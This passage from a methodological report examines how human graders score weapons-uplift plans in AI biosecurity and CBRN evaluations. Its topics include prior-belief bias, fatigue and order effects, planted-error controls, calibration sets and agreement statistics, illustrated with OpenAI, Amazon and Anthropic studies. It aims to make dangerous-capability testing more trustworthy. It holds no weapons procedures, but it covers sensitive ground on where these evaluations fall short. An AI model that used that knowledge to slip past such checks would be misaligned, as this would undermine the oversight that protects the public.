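The thresholds are uncertain too. Gupta and colleagues used a database of 89 past biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. Attackers used an agent in 23 of them, which gives the 26% threshold for delivery. No plot caused 100 or more casualties, so the researchers counted the four that caused at least ten and called the resulting 4% a reasonable upper bound. With only four cases, the true rate of such plots could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The technical panel's 2.6% is within that range, and the operational panel's 19.6% is well above it.

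Both panels also thought a delivered weapon was more likely to cause mass casualties than past attacks would suggest. Dividing each panel's estimate for mass casualties by its estimate for delivery puts that likelihood at about 37% for the technical experts and 78% for the operational experts. Of the 23 past cases in which someone used a biological agent, only 17% caused even ten casualties. Amazon's scenario was an attack at a large public event intended to cause at least 100 serious infections, so a higher figure may be justified. A figure more than four times as high is harder to justify without knowing what the operational experts assumed.

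### Keeping prior beliefs out of the wrong scores

Asking graders for their beliefs before they start would show how much they agree about the plans themselves. If the two graders in the example report 5% and 40% beforehand, and 14% and 67% afterwards, an analyst can calculate that the plans roughly tripled the odds for both. Without the earlier answers, the analyst would see only a 53-point disagreement. Organisers should ask separately about the feasibility of the weapon and the usefulness of AI, since these two beliefs can affect the arms differently.

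Graders' stated prior beliefs will be imprecise. Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, warn that stated beliefs can depend on quirks of the expert and of the method used to ask. Graders who have just written down an estimate, such as 5%, may also anchor on it. Organisers could reduce that risk by asking for estimates some weeks before grading, and could check for anchoring by asking only a random half of the panel and comparing the two halves' grades.

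Balanced panels work best for agreeing on rules. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes a project that brought together 15 researchers who thought that earlier experiments had shown ESP and 14 who didn't. After two rounds of review, they agreed, by criteria fixed in advance, that the protocol for a new experiment was high quality. They could agree because nobody yet knew the result. Specialists who doubt that AI adds to weapons risks and those who worry that it does could similarly agree on a grading rubric before any participant writes a plan.

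Averaging the two camps' probabilities is less useful, because the answer depends on how many people the organisers invite from each. One sceptic and one worried grader from the example average 40%, while three sceptics and one worried grader average 27%. A panel split evenly between the camps can still make the comparison between arms fairer if every plan gets one grader from each. If organisers instead assign two graders to each plan at random, about a quarter of the plans will get two sceptics and another quarter two worried graders. In a small trial, one arm could then easily receive more than its share of sceptics.

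Historical rates would give graders a common starting point. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines past cases with expert judgment to turn capability test results into risk estimates. If both graders in the example began at Amazon's 4%, the same plan would raise both their estimates to 11%. The comparison with the threshold would then depend only on whether they thought the plan was better than a typical past attempt. But the record contains few cases, and most of those attackers had no capable chatbot. Graders who know about a particular weapon should be free to depart from the historical rate if they explain why.

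Scoring accuracy separately from likelihood does the most to keep prior beliefs out of technical scores. Amazon used separate scales, but the same technical experts filled in both, so their beliefs about likelihood could still affect their accuracy scores. One group could instead score accuracy and completeness against the rubric, and a second group could turn those scores into probabilities. The second group could include people with good forecasting records, since the superforecasters came closer than the virologists to the laboratory results. However, that comparison comes from one small survey, which is weak evidence for preferring forecasters.

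The accuracy graders could also check their scepticism. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that biased assimilation comes partly from failing to think about possibilities that conflict with one's beliefs, and tested prompting people to consider them. Before marking down a step, a grader could ask whether it would have passed in a professional scientist's plan, and before accepting one, whether it would have passed in a plan that looked hopeless.

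Organisers would then publish the technical scores, the probabilities and the starting rate used to convert the scores into probabilities. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) highlights the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Keeping the scores separate from the probabilities would let readers who reject the starting rate substitute their own and still use the scores.

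## Grader fatigue, order effects and drift over long sessions

Even a grader with no strong views about AI may mark the fortieth plan differently from the first. How much this matters depends on how many plans each grader reads, how long the sessions last, and whether plans from one arm tend to come later.

### How much the graders read

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon's team reports how many hours the graders worked, but their papers contain enough numbers to roughly estimate the workload.

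OpenAI's 100 participants had five tasks each and produced about 500 answers. One lead expert scored every answer on three scales, giving about 1,500 scores. Grading would take about 67 hours at eight minutes per answer, an invented figure from STREAM's sample text. OpenAI doesn't say in what order the expert graded the answers.

Gupta and colleagues list 178 people in Amazon's crossover group, 178 in the control group and 175 in the treatment group. If everyone in the crossover group submitted two plans, the graders received 709 plans. At the minimum of four gradings per plan, that makes 2,836 gradings, or about 36 per expert if there were 78 experts and 42 if there were 67. Extra gradings to settle disagreements could have increased these numbers by up to 50%.

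The grading load was probably uneven. With two technical readings per plan, each chemical or biological expert would have read about 30 plans. Largely the same 11 people covered both the radiological and the nuclear plans, so each of them would have read about 62. Technical experts gave three marks for every stage of a plan and two for the whole plan. If a biological plan had five graded stages, each expert would have given it 17 marks, or about 520 marks across all the plans they read.

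### Tiredness, contrast and drift

Three separate effects could change a grader's marks over a long series of plans.

| Effect | What changes | Signs in the data | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | The grader reads less carefully | Fewer errors noted, more identical marks in a row, more disagreement with other graders | Should improve |
| Contrast | A middling plan looks better after a poor one | Marks rise after weak plans and fall after strong ones | May weaken |
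| Drift | The grader's standard moves | The same plan gets a different mark weeks later | Persists |

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a possible sign of tiredness, which is longer runs of identical labels. Three people labelled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. Their runs averaged about 1.4 or 1.5 labels at first and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches. Two of the three also began to produce more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement between the labellers fell most steeply. A batch of similar texts would also produce long runs, so this sign is only useful when the texts are in random order.

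Evidence on contrast is mixed. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving a text a lower subjectivity score after several highly subjective ones. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) cites earlier research on a hiring process in which candidates were less likely to pass if they followed someone whom the evaluators had rated generously. But judges in Israeli parole hearings were more likely to release a prisoner if they had just released another, which is the opposite of contrast.

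The mix of plans a grader reads can cause drift. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, had two researchers label uses of a phrase in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. They wanted mostly recent examples for the second batch but kept some from 2019, because the share of a category in a sample can change how readily people apply it. Similarly, a grader who has read 30 hopeless plans may start to call a mediocre one workable.

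### Evidence from essay and speech scoring

The largest body of evidence comes from university coursework. Pei and colleagues analysed 30 million records from Canvas, grading software that lists students alphabetically by surname. Work that teachers graded later got lower marks and more negative, less polite comments, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in graders, assignments and students' grade averages. When teachers graded from Z to A, students at the start of the alphabet got the lower marks, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the pattern.

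The effect was small, a loss of about 0.6 points out of 100 for students with surnames from U to Z, according to The Hechinger Report. Students also asked for regrades more often when teachers had marked their work late in the sequence. Pei and colleagues see this as a sign that the grading got worse, although students with lower marks have more reason to complain anyway.

In a much smaller experiment, marks moved the other way. Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, had four experienced teachers mark 28 English essays of similar standard in a three-hour session. Two of the teachers read them in reverse order. The last 12 essays got higher marks than the first 16, and the teachers wrote fewer comments as the session went on. Perhaps these teachers stopped looking for faults, while the university teachers became less patient with the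 faults they saw. With only four teachers, the difference could also come from their individual habits. Mahshanian and Shahnazari also describe a 2011 study by Drave in which three markers reported fatigue after working for four hours, but their marks showed no sign of it.

*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) examined whether tired graders are less accurate. In the study, 72 raters scored about 14,000 recordings from a test of spoken English. Of these recordings, 5,446 already had an agreed score, so the researchers could measure the raters' accuracy. Raters who worked shorter shifts or shorter sessions were more accurate, more consistent and faster on average. The best results came from a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions.

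Overall accuracy was high, so the long shifts probably lowered it only slightly. But those raters were scoring recorded answers to just four speaking tasks. A weapons plan covers several stages and takes more thought to grade, so its graders may tire sooner.

### The dispute over parole judges

The best-known claim about tired decision-makers comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a meal break.

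Critics objected that the order of cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed lawyers and officials, who said the parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had one. If a session began with represented prisoners and ended with unrepresented ones, the success rate would therefore fall by 20 percentage points even if the judge never tired.

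Glöckner (2016) used simulations in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* to argue that the original estimate of the effect was too large. If approvals take longer than refusals, and a judge avoids starting a long case shortly before a break, the last cases in a session will mostly be quick refusals.

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole system. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. This time approvals fell from about 60% to 30% within a session. Differences in legal representation did not explain the fall, and the researchers found little sign that judges aimed for a particular session length. Officials told them that the prison service set the order randomly at the time, which contradicts what the critics heard. The effect may well be real, but it is probably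 no more than about half as large as Danziger and colleagues reported.

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021) avoids much of this dispute by studying bank credit officers, who could not choose the order of their cases because an electronic system assigned them.

The size of the parole effect is a poor guide to weapons grading, because a tired judge can refuse a request and leave everything as it was, but a grader has no such default. A low mark may come close, since most graders expect an amateur's plan to fail. The direction of the effect is uncertain even among judges. Meier and colleagues cite research in which asylum judges were less likely to approve the earlier applicants of the day.

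### When fatigue changes the measured uplift

Fatigue distorts the comparison between arms most when graders read one arm's plans later than the other's. Suppose a grader reads 40 plans, 20 from each arm, and the true means are 5.0 without the model and 5.5 with it. The grader gets tired and scores each of the last 20 plans 0.4 points too low.

| Invented order | Mean without model | Mean with model | Apparent uplift |
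|---|---|---|---|
| All internet-only plans first | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| All model-assisted plans first | 4.6 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Half of each arm in each half | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Random, with 12 model-assisted plans in the second half | 4.84 | 5.26 | 0.42 |

A random order leaves small imbalances like the one in the last row. In this example, they typically shift one grader's result by about 0.06 points. If 40 graders each get a separately shuffled set, the typical shift in their average falls to about 0.01. But if all 40 read the same plans in the same order, they share an imbalance that averaging doesn't reduce.

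Experts could easily grade one arm first by accident. Amazon's crossover group revised its plans in a second session, so experts who graded plans as they arrived would have read the revised versions last. Drift towards leniency would then have looked like uplift in the revised plans, and drift towards harshness would have hidden any real uplift. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled the plans. The same problem arises when a company compares a new model's trial with one that experts graded months earlier.

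Some errors remain after shuffling. Both means in the third row are 0.2 points too low, which matters if the company compares them with a fixed threshold. A tired grader may also give most plans about the same mark. If this halves the gap between the arms in the second half of the session, the overall uplift falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, even if the order is perfectly balanced. And if tired graders miss more errors in smooth prose than in rough notes, the arm with the more smoothly written plans will gain an advantage.

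### Arranging the order

Pei and colleagues recommend random order for coursework, and it takes almost no effort when software distributes the plans. Strict alternation between arms is a poor substitute. If model-assisted plans are better on average, contrast with the preceding plan would raise their scores and lower those of the internet-only plans.

A Latin square gives more control than simple shuffling. It is a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. Amazon's design produced four kinds of plan in almost equal numbers: control plans, treatment plans, and the crossover group's original and revised versions. A grader could read them in sets of four:

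| Set | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control | Treatment | Revised | Original |
| 2 | Treatment | Original | Control | Revised |
| 3 | Original | Revised | Treatment | Control |
| 4 | Revised | Control | Original | Treatment |

After 16 plans, the grader has read each kind once in every position. Within the sets, each kind also follows every other kind once, which spreads contrast effects evenly across the kinds. The software would then repeat the four sets in a new order with new plans. Graders should not know the scheme, because they could use it to work out which arm a plan came from.

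Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, describe a complete protocol of this kind. (The drift in their title is the distance between a model's answer and a reference answer, not a change in the graders.) Each of 47 volunteers rated ten models' answers to 62 questions, 620 ratings per person:

1. The volunteers rated answers to five practice questions and discussed them as a group. They had to match the experts' ratings at least 80% of the time before they could continue.
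2. A Latin square varied the order of the answers between volunteers, and the rating sheets concealed the models' names.
3. The volunteers could do at most 60 ratings per session and had to take breaks between sessions.

Each volunteer spent about 60 hours on the ratings, over a median of 30 days. At that pace, 60 ratings would take almost six hours, three times as long as the sessions that worked best for Ling and colleagues. The volunteers usually worked only one to four hours a day, so the 60-rating limit probably made little difference. They had also collected the answers from the named models themselves, so they may have recognised some of the answers despite the blinding. A weapons study can avoid this by keeping graders away from the sessions in which participants write their plans.

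### Limiting and dividing the work

The speech-scoring experiment is a reasonable basis for limiting grading to two hours a session and six hours a day. Assuming a plan takes half an hour to grade, a grader could do four in a session and 12 in a day. Amazon's average load would then take three to four days, and an expert who covered both radiological and nuclear plans would need just over five days. OpenAI's lead expert, at eight minutes per answer, would need about 11 days.

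Breaks should help with tiredness, but they don't restore a standard that has drifted. To restore it, graders can reread the rubric and a few agreed examples at the start of each day. To detect drift, organisers can slip already graded plans in among new ones and compare the marks, or estimate it statistically from the scores.

Reading plans for mass murder may also strain graders psychologically. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews evidence of sustained psychological strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material, but treats its effect on their ratings as an open question. Weapons plans are more technical and probably less graphic than much of what moderators see. But Amazon's participants wrote their plans in the role of an attacker, and some experts may have read 60 of them. If graders on the same schedule become strained at the same time, their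 marks may shift in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the shift.

Graders can also divide the work by question, marking every answer to one before starting the next. In a study like OpenAI's, the grader would need to keep only one task's rubric in mind at a time, and a participant's poor answer to one task would be less likely to affect the mark for another. However, reading 100 answers to the same question in a row is monotonous, and the grader has more opportunity to judge each one by contrast with its neighbours. Both arms answered every question, so the comparison between them stays fair if the software reshuffles the answers for each question.

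Amazon's graders, who already had to judge each stage independently, could have graded one stage in every plan before moving on to the next stage. But they would then have had to reread each whole plan to estimate its overall chance of success, adding to an already heavy workload.

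## Control responses and calibration sets as tests of graders

Nobody knows the true quality of an ordinary weapons plan, but organisers can test graders with control responses, which are answers they already know some fact about. They may know who wrote the answer, that it contains a certain mistake, or that the same grader has read it before, as when they mix an already graded plan in with new ones. In a calibration set, each answer also has an agreed score. Both methods compare graders with something other than one another, so they can expose errors that a whole panel shares.

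### What each kind of control reveals

| Control response | How organisers make it | What it can reveal | What can confuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written answer | A specialist does the participants' task in the same format | Different marking of human work; top marks that nobody can reach | The expert's answer may really be better or worse |
| Planted error | A specialist changes one step so that it would fail | Missed mistakes | The answer may contain other errors |
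| Exact repeat | The same grader gets the same answer twice, weeks apart | Inconsistency | The grader may remember it |
| Polished and plain versions | An editor rewrites an answer without changing its content, and different graders score each version | Marks for style | Rewriting may make the content clearer |

Expert-written answers are useful even when no one suspects a bias against human work. In RAND's study, no plan reached 7, the minimum for a satisfactory plan. If the graders had also scored a professional's plan blind alongside the others, a score of 8 would have told readers that the participants' plans were poor, while a 5 would have meant that the graders might have been too strict for anyone to pass. Amazon's study has a similar problem. Its graders rated model-assisted work against an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues do not mention giving them any such teacher's work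 for comparison.

Organisers can't tell from one expert's answer whether graders mark human work differently, since higher or lower marks may reflect the answer's quality. They could keep the scientific content of an expert's answer the same and vary only whether it reads like a person's work or a chatbot's. Alternatively, they could randomly label the answer as human or AI work.

Experts miss many planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent papers containing nine deliberate major errors each to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some of them then received training, and the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since two fatal flaws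 are enough to reject a paper.

Amazon's grading instructions would make it hard to test graders with planted errors. Amazon told technical experts to take missing or inaccurate steps into account without reporting which steps these were or what was wrong with them. This saves time and avoids creating a written list of corrections to weapons plans, but an individual grader's answers would not show whether the grader had noticed a planted error. Organisers would have to give the sound version of a response to some graders and the flawed version to others, and check whether the flawed version got lower marks.

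Responses with planted errors also need sound passages, because a grader who objects to every step will catch all the errors. Organisers therefore have to count false alarms too.

Giving a grader the same response twice measures the noise in their scores. In *Repeatability and reproducibility of decisions by latent fingerprint examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90.1% of their decisions that they didn't. Weapons graders use finer scales, so exact agreement should be rarer. If the differences between a grader's first and second scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of about one point (1.4 ÷ √2). Repeats can't detect a stable bias, because a grader who always adds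 a point for good prose will add it both times.

### Weapons evaluations that came close

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes the nearest thing to an expert-written control in a weapons evaluation. Forty-six biology experts compared OpenAI's models' answers to long questions about biological threats with answers by human experts. They judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to understand and which gave a procedure that would be easier to carry out. The version of o1 without safety training won 75%, 69% and 80% of its comparisons on these criteria, respectively.

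OpenAI picked each human answer at random from the three that scored highest in an earlier test, and adjusted the formatting to reduce differences in style. This is better than comparing the model with an average expert. But an answer that comes top in one round of grading usually owes part of its score to luck or to the graders' tastes, so a second group of graders will tend to score it lower. OpenAI does not say whether the evaluators knew which answer came from a model. Because each question had only three human answers to draw on, the evaluators' thousands of comparisons were far from independent.

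The exercise tested only the models, but a few extra pairs of answers could have tested the evaluators too. For example, OpenAI could have shown some evaluators two copies of the same expert answer, one with a serious mistake added. An evaluator who chose the flawed copy about half the time would not have been judging accuracy.

The same document also describes a qualification test for graders. Nine radiological and nuclear specialists received training on OpenAI's four risk levels, took a 20-question quiz to confirm that they understood them, and then rated their own conversations with the model. The quiz could not show whether two specialists would give the same conversation the same rating.

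OpenAI sent the four conversations initially rated High or above to further experts, who lowered all of them to Medium or Low. The final count was 32 Low and 10 Medium. OpenAI describes no such review for conversations that started at Low or Medium, so this check could correct ratings that were too high but not ones that were too low. The reviewers could also infer the initial rating of any conversation they were sent. Mixing in a random sample of conversations rated Low would have removed that clue and tested whether some initial ratings were too low.

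In the September 2026 exercise, a partial successor to these tests, biologists worked on a crop disease. Anthropic had the same graders score all five teams, two with specialists in plant disease and three with general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Even if both specialist teams had scored highest, the exercise could not have provided strong evidence that the graders recognised expertise, because two teams picked at random from five would be the top two one time in ten. The organisers also knew only the teams' backgrounds, not how good their plans were.

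A control response would have been easier to produce for Anthropic's April 2026 laboratory-protocol trial because, as Anthropic notes, the task concerned a procedure that scientists had already published. The organisers could have put the published version into the participants' format and sent it to the graders with the other responses. If a procedure known to work had received four critical failures, about as many as the participants with Claude Mythos Preview averaged, the rubric or the graders would have been at fault. One or two failures would not be alarming, since published methods sometimes leave out details that specialists take for granted.

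Gupta and colleagues do not describe giving Amazon's graders any plans with agreed scores. In one table they mention a "calibration test" in which the model helped users reach expert-level nuclear plans, but they do not explain the phrase. It seems to refer to a test of the model's help rather than of the graders. Anthropic does not mention any control responses in its accounts of its two April trials.

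### A calibration set from selection to removal

The answers in a calibration set should ideally come from a pilot study. They should cover the whole scale, with extra answers near the score that counts as dangerous. A random sample would cover the scale poorly in a trial like Reflection AI's, where 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The set should also include badly written answers that are correct and well-written answers that are wrong, so that graders can't pass by rewarding good writing.

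Several specialists then score each answer alone and write down their reasons before they discuss it. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes a strict version of this stage for 750 life-science research tasks, though it is not a weapons evaluation. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks also wrote the rubrics, and each task went through at least two rounds of expert review. Reviews had to rest on a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of the experts.

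A 90% rule makes the agreed answers easier to defend, but it tends to remove the cases on which graders are most likely to differ. A weapons calibration set of obviously hopeless and obviously competent plans would be easy to pass and would reveal little about how well graders judge borderline plans. For borderline plans, organisers could set a range of acceptable scores instead of a single one.

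Graders then train by marking some of the answers before reading the agreed scores and the reasons for them. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report any such training. In their invented example, graders spend two hours on the rubric and practice answers. Training seems to make graders more consistent without making them equally strict. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (1998), Sara Weigle followed 16 scorers of English essays, half of them new to the work. Training made each person's scoring more predictable, but some remained stricter than others.

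Graders then have to pass a test on answers they have not discussed. Aledhari and colleagues used a test with five practice questions and an 80% pass mark, though for rating chatbots' answers to general questions rather than for a weapons evaluation. Its sample answers covered all five points of the scale, but some volunteers may have passed by remembering the group discussion.

The number of ratings in the test matters as much as the pass mark. The table shows the chance of passing at 80%.

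| How often the grader really matches the agreed score | Chance of passing with 5 ratings | Chance of passing with 25 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 3% |
| 70% | 53% | 19% |
| 90% | 92% | 97% |

A third of quite poor graders would pass a five-rating test. With 25 ratings, almost none would pass, and the pass rate for good graders would barely fall. Organisers also have to decide what counts as a match. On an 11-point scale, agreement within one point is a more realistic standard than an exact match.

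All 47 of Aledhari and colleagues' volunteers completed the study, and their agreement was good overall (an intraclass correlation of 0.84). But one volunteer was furthest from the reference answers in 68.4% of the combinations of model and question. If the volunteers had been alike, each would have been furthest in about 2%. Part of the gap may come from differences in the answers they graded, since each volunteer had collected a separate set from the models. Leaving this person out did not change the main findings, but in a study with two graders per plan, one such grader could have a large effect on the results.

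Graders who pass a test at the start may still grade poorly a month later, so organisers also hide answers that have already been scored among the real ones. In a study the size of Amazon's, where each expert read around 40 plans, making one plan in 20 a hidden check would give each expert only two, too few to judge an individual. But 67 experts would provide 134 checks in total, enough to show whether the whole panel had become stricter or more lenient.

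The last stage is deciding what to do about graders who fail. Suppose a grader gets ten hidden checks, and the organisers stop anyone who gets two or more wrong. That rule would stop 26% of graders whose true error rate is only 10%. Raising the limit to four or more wrong would stop about 1% of them, but would let through 38% of graders whose true error rate is 40%. A sensible compromise is to retrain graders at the lower limit and remove them at the higher one. Someone else should then regrade the plans they scored since their last successful check.

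Removing a grader is a serious step when specialists are scarce. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the human-run evaluations behind Anthropic's decision may have involved fewer than ten experts. With three people assessing chemical weapons, removing one would lose a third of the panel. Organisers should set the rule for removal before they see any scores, so that they can't be suspected of dropping a grader for giving an inconvenient answer.

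### What examination boards and forensic laboratories have found

Examination boards in England use hidden checks on a large scale. Senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for some answers, and software then mixes these answers, called seeds, into each examiner's work. Examiners whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones have to stop marking until a supervisor has dealt with the problem.

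The seeds also measure how well the whole system works. For *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used them to estimate the probability that a candidate receives the grade that the definitive marks would have given. It ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Grading weapons plans is more like marking the English essays, because graders have to weigh many acceptable answers. Grade boundaries exaggerate the inconsistency, since a difference of one mark can change a grade, but seeding had clearly not made essay marking uniform.

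These figures describe marking that already included seeding, so they don't show how much worse the marking would be without it. Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004), in *What makes marking reliable?*, studied the related practice of training meetings and found no detectable improvement in reliability when examiners discussed the marking together. The strongest argument for seeds is therefore that they reveal problems in time for someone to regrade the affected answers.

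A study of drug-testing laboratories shows why the checks should be hidden. *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985) reported a blind test of 13 laboratories that screened urine for methadone clinics, using samples that looked like ordinary patients' samples. Depending on the laboratory, staff missed morphine in 5% to 100% of the samples that contained it. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. Methods have improved a great deal since then, but people still have the same reasons to take extra care when they know they are being tested.

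The Houston Forensic Science Center runs one of the best-documented modern blind-testing programmes. Its quality staff make up cases and submit them as if they came from the police. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the staff submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 of those, or about 6%, as tests.

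The results depend on what counts as an error. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) analysed 376 fingerprints from 144 of the centre's blind cases. Examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, though they made other kinds of error. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported no false matches or false exclusions in 51 cases, but examiners called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive when there was a definite right answer. A weapons grader can similarly avoid obvious errors by giving nearly every plan a middling mark. Organisers should therefore check whether a grader's scores separate good controls from bad ones, as well as how far each score is from the agreed one.

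Houston's programme shows that blind tests are practical and can find problems, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether they make analysts more accurate. Forensic tests have an advantage over weapons grading because the staff who prepare a case know which finger left the print or which gun fired the bullet. In a weapons plan, planted errors are the closest equivalent to these known answers, because an agreed score for the whole plan is still an opinion.

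### A grader who misses 6 of 20 planted errors

Suppose organisers plant 20 serious errors in otherwise sound answers, and a grader misses six, a miss rate of 30%. The 95% confidence interval is 15% to 52% by Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples. The grader could therefore be fairly careful or could be missing half of all serious errors. This result is enough reason to talk to the grader and run more checks, but hardly enough to dismiss the grader.

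Suppose that ten of the errors were in polished answers and ten in plain ones, and that the grader missed four in the polished answers and two in the plain ones. The miss rates of 40% and 20% are only weak evidence that polished prose hides errors. If style made no difference and the six misses fell at random, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 63% of the time.

Comparing two miss rates takes many more planted errors than estimating one. If the same total is split evenly between the two versions, each rate is estimated from half as many errors, and the difference between the rates includes the uncertainty of both, so the margin of error roughly doubles. The figures below assume a miss rate of about 30% for both versions.

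| Planted errors in total | Margin for the overall miss rate | Margin for the difference between polished and plain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±20 points | ±40 points |
| 80 | ±10 points | ±20 points |
| 160 | ±7 points | ±14 points |
| 320 | ±5 points | ±10 points |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 20%, a test needs about 80 errors in each of the two versions. For a difference between 35% and 25%, it needs about 330 in each.

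A 20-percentage-point drop in graders' error detection on more polished plans would be worth detecting. Suppose that each plan contains five serious errors, that graders deduct half a point for each one they spot, and that the model makes plans more polished without reducing the number of errors. The model arm would gain 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 points from the additional missed errors alone, half of Amazon's one-point threshold.

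One grader could not reasonably look for 160 errors, but eight graders could look for 20 each. Half the graders would see a given error in the polished version and half in the plain one, so differences in how hard the errors are to find would cancel out. The 160 results would not be fully independent, because some graders are more careful than others and some errors are missed by everyone. Organisers should therefore use more graders and more errors than the simple calculation gives. They should also spread the errors over many answers, since a grader who skims one plan may miss every error in it.

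### Biased keys, recognisable controls and hazardous plans

The agreed scores in a calibration set reflect the beliefs of the people who set them. If sceptics set the scores, a grader who takes the plans more seriously will fail the test, and the graders who pass will agree with one another because the test selected people who score as the sceptics do. Their high agreement would then look like evidence of accuracy. OpenAI tuned the automatic grader for its long biological questions until it agreed with one trusted biosecurity expert, and this could have built that expert's judgments into the grader in the same way.

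Experts can dispute even a factual answer key. The o1 card describes multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific to test practical knowledge. The median expert chose the official answer 57% of the time, and a consensus of experts chose it 80% of the time. The questions were meant to be obscure, so most of the disagreement may have been ignorance, but some of the official answers could also be wrong. Organisers can limit this problem by selecting graders with controls that depend on facts, such as an impossible quantity, and using agreed likelihood scores to describe how graders differ without failing anyone.

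Graders may also recognise the controls. A professional's plan stands out among amateur ones, and an error that contradicts the rest of the text looks planted. Houston's low rate of recognition is encouraging, but its staff made the cases look like ordinary police work. Organisers of weapons evaluations can likewise give the controls the same form, length and flaws as real submissions. They could also ask graders to flag any answer they suspect is a control. If graders flag real submissions as often as controls, they cannot tell the two apart.

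The hardest limitation to overcome is that planted-error controls are hazardous to make. The organisers need a sound plan to start from, and although the planted error makes it less workable, the answer key lists exactly what to correct. The safest source is the participants' own plans. A specialist can add one more fatal mistake to a plan that already has several, without repairing anything, and the organisers can compare the marks for the two versions. This works poorly for plans that already score close to zero, because the score can barely fall.

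McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers can leave sensitive material out of a public report, share it with an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. The same body could write the controls and hold the key, which would keep both from the company whose model is being evaluated.

Harmless stand-in tasks avoid most of the danger, and some already exist. OpenAI adapted 108 questions for one test in the o1 system card. Each question describes a common published laboratory procedure with serious errors added and the failed result, and test-takers have to say how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42%. Experts averaged 38.4% on a similar published test. The nineteen scientists knew that something was wrong and had been told the result, while a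 grader reading a weapons plan gets neither clue. But the scientists also had to provide a fix, which is harder than noticing the mistake.

A stand-in tests a grader fairly only if it requires the same knowledge as the responses the grader will score. An expert who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic suggested that the model may seem most helpful on subjects a user knows least about, partly because the user can't recognise its errors there. A virologist who finds every mistake in a routine virology procedure may still miss one in the engineering part of a weapons plan, so each expert should be tested on finding errors in every field they will score.

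Organisers could test Amazon's operational experts, who judge whether an attacker would be caught, with disguised accounts of old criminal plots, since laboratory procedures would be no use for this. Each account would stop before the end, and the experts would estimate whether the police stopped the plot. Organisers would know the real outcomes, but they would have to avoid famous plots.

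## What statistical analysis of the scores can reveal about graders

Control responses take time to prepare and grade. An analyst can also learn about the graders from their scores for ordinary plans after grading is over, provided that at least two people scored some of the same plans.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. It can be high by chance when most answers deserve the same score. Suppose two graders each pass 3 of 20 amateur plans and fail the other 17, but only one plan gets a pass from both. They agree on 16 plans, or 80%. Two people who each passed three plans at random would agree on 74.5% on average.

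Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

For these two graders, kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, which is poor. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two scores on a scale are close but not identical.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

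It works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so it suits a study like Amazon's, in which each expert read only some of the plans.

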